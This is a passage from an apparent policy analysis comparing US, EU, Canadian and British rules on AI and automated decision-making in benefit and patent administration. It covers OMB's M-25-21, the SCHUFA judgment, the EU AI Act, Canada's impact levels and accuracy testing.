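The sixth practice adds little for disability claimants, who already have several levels of appeal that the agency can extend to decisions made with AI. The fourth comes closest to requiring agencies to test whether staff catch errors, because they must assess whether operators can interpret the output and act on it. An agency could do that by planting known errors in real work, but the memorandum does not clearly rule out using a short online course with a quiz at the end instead.

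Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they followed these practices, and must safely stop using any high-impact AI that does not comply. There are two exceptions. First, the chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system if following it would increase the overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must renew the waiver each year, report it to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary. Second, a pilot of limited scale and duration is exempt if the chief AI officer certifies it and people can opt out where possible, though the agency should still apply the practices where practicable. The patent office's planned small trials of generative AI could qualify as exempt pilots.

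M-25-21 also doesn't treat software as AI if people have defined its behaviour entirely through rules. In VA's automatic death benefits, the component that reads scanned death certificates may be AI, but the rules that grant the benefit are not, and the memorandum applies only to the AI function. Oddly, VA could therefore have heavier duties for a summary that a rater reads before deciding than for a program that pays survivors with no human involved. Section 701(b) of the PACT Act addresses automated grants, but VA's lawyers consider its principles aspirational.

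OMB states that memorandum M-25-21 creates no rights for the public. A claimant whose agency skipped the required testing can complain or appeal against the decision, but can't rely on the memorandum alone to challenge the lack of testing.

### How agencies classify their tools

Federal agencies publish yearly inventories of their AI uses. In 2025, 41 agencies listed more than 3,600 uses and labeled 445 of them (12.3%) high-impact, according to *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), a study by Brookings, a Washington think tank. The year before, agencies had placed 16.5% of uses in the nearest Biden-era categories. Brookings found 32 uses that had lost the stricter label. In more than half of those cases, the agency's reason was that the AI's output was not the principal basis for a decision.

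Patent search has no public label showing whether it is high-impact, because the Department of Commerce, which includes the patent office, left that category out of its 2025 inventory, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’*. The department could argue that SimSearch only supplies documents and that examiners base their decisions on their own comparisons. That is a fair description of a rejection, in which the examiner has to explain how a document defeats a claim, but it fits a grant less well. An examiner allows a claim partly because they found nothing against it, and an empty or irrelevant list of results contributes to that conclusion.

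Social Security listed nine of its 33 AI uses as high-impact, according to AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent tabulation of OMB's data. The total does not show whether Quick Disability Determinations, IMAGEN or Insight are among the nine. Brookings counts 17 Social Security uses that support service delivery or benefits processing, so at least eight of those must not be listed as high-impact. On its web page for these documents, *Super intelligence at Social Security*, the agency has replaced the term "AI" with "super intelligence" and says it has used the technology for more than 20 years.

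VA reported the most high-impact uses of any agency, 215 out of 367. MeriTalk counts 138 of the 367 as deployed and 72 as retired, and most of the others are still in development. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) counts 174 high-impact tools in development or operation.

One of the 215 fills in parts of a memo that claims processors write about a veteran's exposure to toxic substances. According to Nextgov/FCW, VA estimates that the memo can take 30 to 60 minutes by hand and says the software "does not make any decisions about the claims". VA still labelled it high-impact. Military Times reports that, by VA's figures, the software is 98.12% accurate and has saved about 54,600 hours across more than 181,000 forms, or about 18 minutes each.

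The meaning of VA's 98.12% accuracy rate depends on whether it counted whole forms or individual answers. If it counted forms, about 3,400 of the 181,000 contained an error. If it counted answers, and each form had ten with independent errors, about 17% of forms would contain at least one error (1 − 0.9812¹⁰). Either figure could be acceptable if processors corrected the mistakes, but the software's accuracy rate doesn't measure how many they corrected.

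The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) reached the opposite conclusion about a tool that, like VA's memo tool, extracts facts for an official to use. The HHS tool uses AI to extract details from scanned notices about parents separated from their children at the border. HHS first presumed that the tool was high-impact, then decided otherwise because it was "narrowly focused on extracting key data points" and its output was not a principal basis for a decision.

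Quinn Anex-Ries, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told FedScoop that HHS appeared to be using the phrase "a principal basis" to avoid the safeguards, and complained that its published justification was only two sentences long. HHS could reply that extracting a date is less risky than judging a person, and that labelling every extraction tool high-impact would leave reviewers less time for the dangerous ones. But VA's early blood-pressure summaries also only extracted data, and one missing reading was enough to distort a veteran's rating.

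OMB's test depends on the part the output actually plays in the decision, not on what the agency intends. VA's inventory describes Automated Decision Support, the software that writes those summaries, as "not intended to replace trained claims processors". To apply the test, VA would have to find out how often raters decide from the summary without opening the records.

Agencies have published little about the safeguards. Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the risk information that OMB requires. AI Analytics found an established appeal process for only 16 of the 445 high-impact uses. Agencies reported that a process was in progress for another 78 and not applicable for 34, and they left the field blank for 317. Veterans and disability claimants have a legal right to appeal even where the field is blank. Agencies published these inventories before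 the April 2026 deadline, so the gaps don't prove that they missed it.

VA told Military Times that it completes an impact assessment before using any high-impact system and discontinues those that can't comply. Officials at the Government Accountability Office (GAO) described a stricter standard to the paper: "Show me, don't just tell me." They want documents that an independent third party can follow. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies report many uses of ordinary commercial software together, so some tools may not appear separately in the public inventory. For example, the inventory might not show that a claims processor had asked an office chatbot to summarise a file.

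### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

European law gives individuals more direct rights. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, protects people from decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The protection applies whether the software uses AI or fixed rules, so it would cover a European version of Robodebt or of VA's automatic death benefits.

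There are three exceptions. Software may decide alone if the decision is necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's interests. Benefit agencies normally have to rely on the third exception. German social security law, for instance, allows an agency to issue a decision entirely by machine if nothing in the case calls for an official to handle it. The agency must still consider any important facts the person supplies that the automatic procedure would miss.

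Disability claims face a further restriction because they involve health data. Software may decide a claim using this data only if the claimant explicitly consents or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest. Consent is a doubtful ground for a public agency, since a person who needs the benefit can hardly refuse.

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union made it harder for organisations to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve an automated result, which they had seemed able to do for years. The case concerned the German credit agency SCHUFA. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor SCHUFA score. When she asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined the method in general terms, but withheld the details as a trade secret. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the bank made the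 decision.

The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The judges reasoned that a narrower reading would leave a gap in the law. The bank could claim a person had made the decision but be unable to explain the score, while the company that could explain it would have no duty to do so.

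In February 2025 the same court strengthened the right to an explanation in a case about another credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria. It ruled that a person can demand an understandable account of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to their data, and that a complicated formula isn't enough.

### An evidence summary and a triage flag

SCHUFA's score was a single number, but most benefit tools produce something less definite. If a European benefit agency used a summary sheet like VA's, a court would probably not treat a list of blood-pressure readings as a decision, even if the list was incomplete, because it makes no prediction or judgement about the claimant. An on-screen statement that the claimant meets a legal requirement is closer to SCHUFA's score. If officials accepted such statements in almost every case without opening the records, a court could reasonably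 find that the software had made the decisions.

A triage flag is easier to compare with the SCHUFA score because it usually comes from a score itself. Social Security's fast track also divides the work as in the SCHUFA case, with the federal agency's model scoring the claim and a state agency deciding it. But the flag can only speed up an award, and a court probably wouldn't consider the slightly longer wait for everyone else as significant as a refusal.

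A flag for probable refusals would be different. If officials refused nearly every flagged claim, a claimant could argue that the flag was the real decision. The agency would answer that the claims were weak and that its staff had judged each one on the evidence. A high rate of agreement is consistent with both explanations. In an invented example, officials refuse 93 of every 100 flagged claims, and the agency then hides the flag from them on a random half of such claims. If they still refuse 90 in 100 when the flag is hidden, it has little effect on their decisions, but if they refuse only 60, they are relying on it heavily.

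Agencies seldom run such tests, and the SCHUFA judgment doesn't require them to. A claimant would have to make their case in court using the agency's procedures, staff testimony and statistics. The judgment still gives agencies a reason to keep good records of when officials depart from the software's output, since those records would be their best evidence that a person made the decision.

### The EU AI Act

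The EU AI Act regulates the system itself and puts duties on both its provider and the public body that uses it. The Act classes AI as high-risk if it is intended to evaluate people's eligibility for essential public benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. A model that scored disability claims would normally be high-risk.

The Act exempts systems that pose no significant risk of harm, including because they don't materially influence a decision's outcome. The exemption covers four kinds of task. The first is preparatory work for an assessment, and the Act's recitals list indexing, searching, text processing and translating documents as examples. The second is improving the result of work a person has already completed, and the third is narrow procedural tasks. The fourth is detecting departures from earlier patterns of decision-making, as long as the software doesn't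 replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper review.

A tool like Social Security's Insight, which checks a judge's draft for contradictions, could well qualify for one of these exemptions. A medical search tool would probably qualify as preparatory. However, the exemptions never cover profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person such as health or behaviour. A model that estimated each claimant's chance of being disabled would therefore remain high-risk even if an official made every decision.

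An evidence summary lies near the boundary of the AI Act's exemption for preparatory tasks. If the system only copies readings and dates from the file, the provider can describe its task as preparatory, but if it assesses whether the claimant's evidence is sufficient, it has begun to evaluate the claim. The provider makes this assessment before putting the system on the market, based largely on its intended use, and must document it. The SCHUFA test under the GDPR depends much more on how people actually use the system. The same summary could therefore be exempt under the AI Act but count as an automated decision under the GDPR if overworked officials came to follow its conclusions without looking further.

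Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy". Providers must state that level, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use. This is stricter than the American memorandum, under which agencies should test systems but don't have to give users an accuracy figure. A European benefit agency would know what accuracy the provider claimed, but it would still need to ask whether the provider had tested the system on complete medical files and whether the figure accounted for missing evidence.

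Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They should also remain aware of automation bias. The agency that uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. The Act doesn't specify how much time overseers need for each case or require anyone to measure how many errors they catch.

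Authority is the most concrete of those conditions. Australia plans to let officials approve a computed disability support budget but not change its amount, and an official in that position would have trouble meeting the condition. But the AI Act probably wouldn't apply to that budget, because it doesn't cover software that only carries out rules written by people.

These duties are not yet in force. The EU originally set them to begin in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for benefit systems. The delay gives suppliers and agencies time to prepare while standards bodies finish the technical standards meant to define how to comply. Until the duties apply, claimants must rely on the GDPR and national law. Systems already in use may have longer, because the original Act gave public authorities until August 2030 to bring older high-risk systems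 into line.

### Where patent examination falls

Patent examination is not on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. The closest entry covers AI that helps judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a case. Patent offices are administrative bodies, not judicial authorities, although a tool that compares claims with prior art seems to do similar work. The entry might apply if a court used such a tool to decide whether a patent was valid.

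The European Patent Office (EPO) is a special case because it belongs to an international organisation separate from the EU, with its own immunities and data protection rules. National patent offices in EU countries do have to follow the AI Act, but their search tools would not ordinarily be classed as high-risk.

Article 22 of the GDPR offers patent applicants little protection because it covers individuals, and most applicants are companies. An inventor who applied in their own name could argue that an automated refusal had a legal effect on them, but the software would have analysed the description of the invention more than facts about the inventor.

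A sensible reason for this light treatment is that a wrongly refused patent applicant usually has a lawyer and loses money, while a wrongly refused disability claimant may lose the means to live. But giving applicants rights would not help uncover wrongly granted patents. Patent law protects outsiders by letting them challenge patents after grant, and measuring what the search tools miss is left to the patent offices.

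### Canada's impact levels

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making starts from the likely harm of the decision. It covers technology that assists or replaces an official's judgement in administrative decisions, including systems that use fixed rules. A department must answer a long questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, before using such a system. The score puts the system at one of four levels:

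| Level | Score | Likely effects | Who makes the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none; brief and reversible | Software may |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate; short-term and probably reversible | Software may |
| III | 51–75% | High; lasting and hard to reverse | A person must |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high; permanent | A person must |

The directive also requires departments to tell people about the automation, explain decisions, test for bias and other problems, and offer a way to challenge the result. Higher levels carry stricter duties, such as more thorough outside review and explanation. Refusing someone disability support for years seems to belong at level III or IV, but the level depends on how the department answers the questionnaire.

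Departments can lower the score by planning safeguards. If their answers earn at least 80% of the available points for reducing risk, the assessment takes 15% off the score. A system with a raw score of 56% would then drop from level III to level II, where software may make the final decision. Rewarding safeguards such as consultation and testing makes sense, but it's less clear that promising them should remove the requirement for a human decision, especially before anyone has checked that they work.

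Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government* (2026) praises Canada for requiring a transparent risk score and consultation with certain stakeholders from the start of a project. It suggests adding a public comment period. Outsiders could then question a department's answers before the department settled on a risk level. Canada launched a public register of government AI in 2025.

Even at levels III and IV, the directive ensures that an official makes the final decision, but not that the official reads the file or has time to disagree with the software. Green's argument about untested oversight applies here, since a department could meet the requirement with reviewers who catch very few errors.

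### Britain's "meaningful human involvement"

Britain addressed that weakness more directly in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which rewrote its version of Article 22. Under the new wording, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. The government can define by regulation what counts as meaningful.

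The phrase rules out approval given with almost no review. If a British official approved software's proposals as fast as the VA employee who authorised a decision about every four minutes, a court might well doubt that the official's involvement was meaningful. The case would be harder if an official spent 20 minutes on a software summary but never opened the file behind it. The official would have thought about the claim, but only on the evidence that the software had selected.

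Parliament defined human involvement more carefully but also allowed more automation. Organisations may now let software alone make most significant decisions, if they tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. The old restrictions remain mainly for sensitive data, including health data, so a disability agency would still need either explicit consent, or a legal basis together with a substantial public interest, before letting software decide alone.

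The Social Security Act 1998 may already provide a legal basis for automated benefit decisions. It allows a decision to be made by an official or "by a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible". Parliament wrote those words long before current AI, when benefit computers mostly applied fixed rules and did sums. Under the 1998 Act, an official could be responsible for the computer without seeing any of the claims it decides, whereas the 2025 Act requires meaningful human involvement in each decision unless an exception applies.

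### Why the rules set no accuracy figure

OMB asks for testing and an "appropriate level" of performance, and the EU's AI Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy that is declared. Canada requires testing but sets no minimum score. Article 22 of the GDPR and its British replacement cover who decides and what safeguards people have, and they set no accuracy threshold either. Social Security's accuracy standard for state agencies does include a number, but it applies to the finished decision, regardless of who or what contributed to it.

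Lawmakers have good reasons to avoid a universal figure. The tools do different jobs, and 95% accuracy might be excellent for predicting which claims will succeed but terrible for copying dates from a form. A single percentage also hides which mistakes the software makes. Consider two invented systems that each decide 1,000 disability claims and get 950 right:

| | Wrong refusals | Wrong awards | Accuracy |
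|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 10 | 40 | 95% |
| System B | 40 | 10 | 95% |

System B leaves four times as many eligible people without an income, but both systems would pass a 90% accuracy threshold and fail a 96% one.

The correct answer can also be uncertain, particularly on obviousness or on how much a claimant can still do. An agency that had to meet a legal minimum could choose test cases with clear answers and report a high score, from which the public would learn little about difficult claims. A minimum set in legislation would also become outdated as software improves, and one that was demanding in 2026 might be low enough to permit poor work a few years later.

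If the law sets no minimum accuracy, an agency can decide what is "appropriate" after seeing the results. But a legal minimum of 95% would not have caught the faults in VA's blood-pressure summaries, because VA's own reviewers had scored the summaries at 100%. A shared definition of an error and a reviewer with no stake in the project would have revealed the faults much sooner.

A better rule would require each agency to set its own error limits before testing, with separate limits for omissions, wrong refusals and wrong awards, and to publish the test results. The agency should also compare officials using the software with officials working without it. Current rules already cover parts of this. In OMB's impact assessment, agencies compare the expected benefit with existing processes, and the AI Act requires suppliers to declare how they measured accuracy.

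The testing would be expensive for small programmes. Measuring an accuracy of about 97% to within one percentage point requires a random sample of roughly 1,100 cases, and more if the agency wants separate results for each medical condition. An agency that can't afford this could accept a less precise estimate and use the software only for tasks where errors are easy to reverse. It could also share test results with other agencies that use the same product.

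### The rules compared

The table gives the main position under each set of rules. Other laws may add requirements. For example, US statutes give disability claimants an appeal, and the European Patent Convention requires three examiners.

| Rule | Who must decide | Numerical accuracy required | What the affected person can demand | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, M-25-21 | No general requirement for a human decision; high-impact AI needs suitable human oversight | None | Human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate; the memorandum itself creates no rights | OMB and each agency's chief AI officer |
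| EU, GDPR Article 22 | A person, unless a contract, explicit consent or a law allows software to decide; stricter for health data | None | Safeguards such as human intervention and a chance to contest the decision; an explanation of the logic | Data protection authorities and courts |
| EU, AI Act (benefit systems from December 2027) | No general requirement for a human decision; competent people with authority must oversee high-risk systems | None, but the supplier must declare the level | Notice that the agency uses the system; an explanation of its role in an adverse decision | National market surveillance authorities |
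| Canada, automated decisions directive | A person at levels III and IV; software may decide at levels I and II | None | Notice, an explanation and a way to challenge the decision | The Treasury Board; courts can review individual decisions |
| Britain, 2025 Act | Software may decide most cases with safeguards; decisions using health data need meaningful human involvement unless an exception applies | None | Information about the decision, a chance to comment, human intervention and a way to contest it | The data protection regulator and courts |
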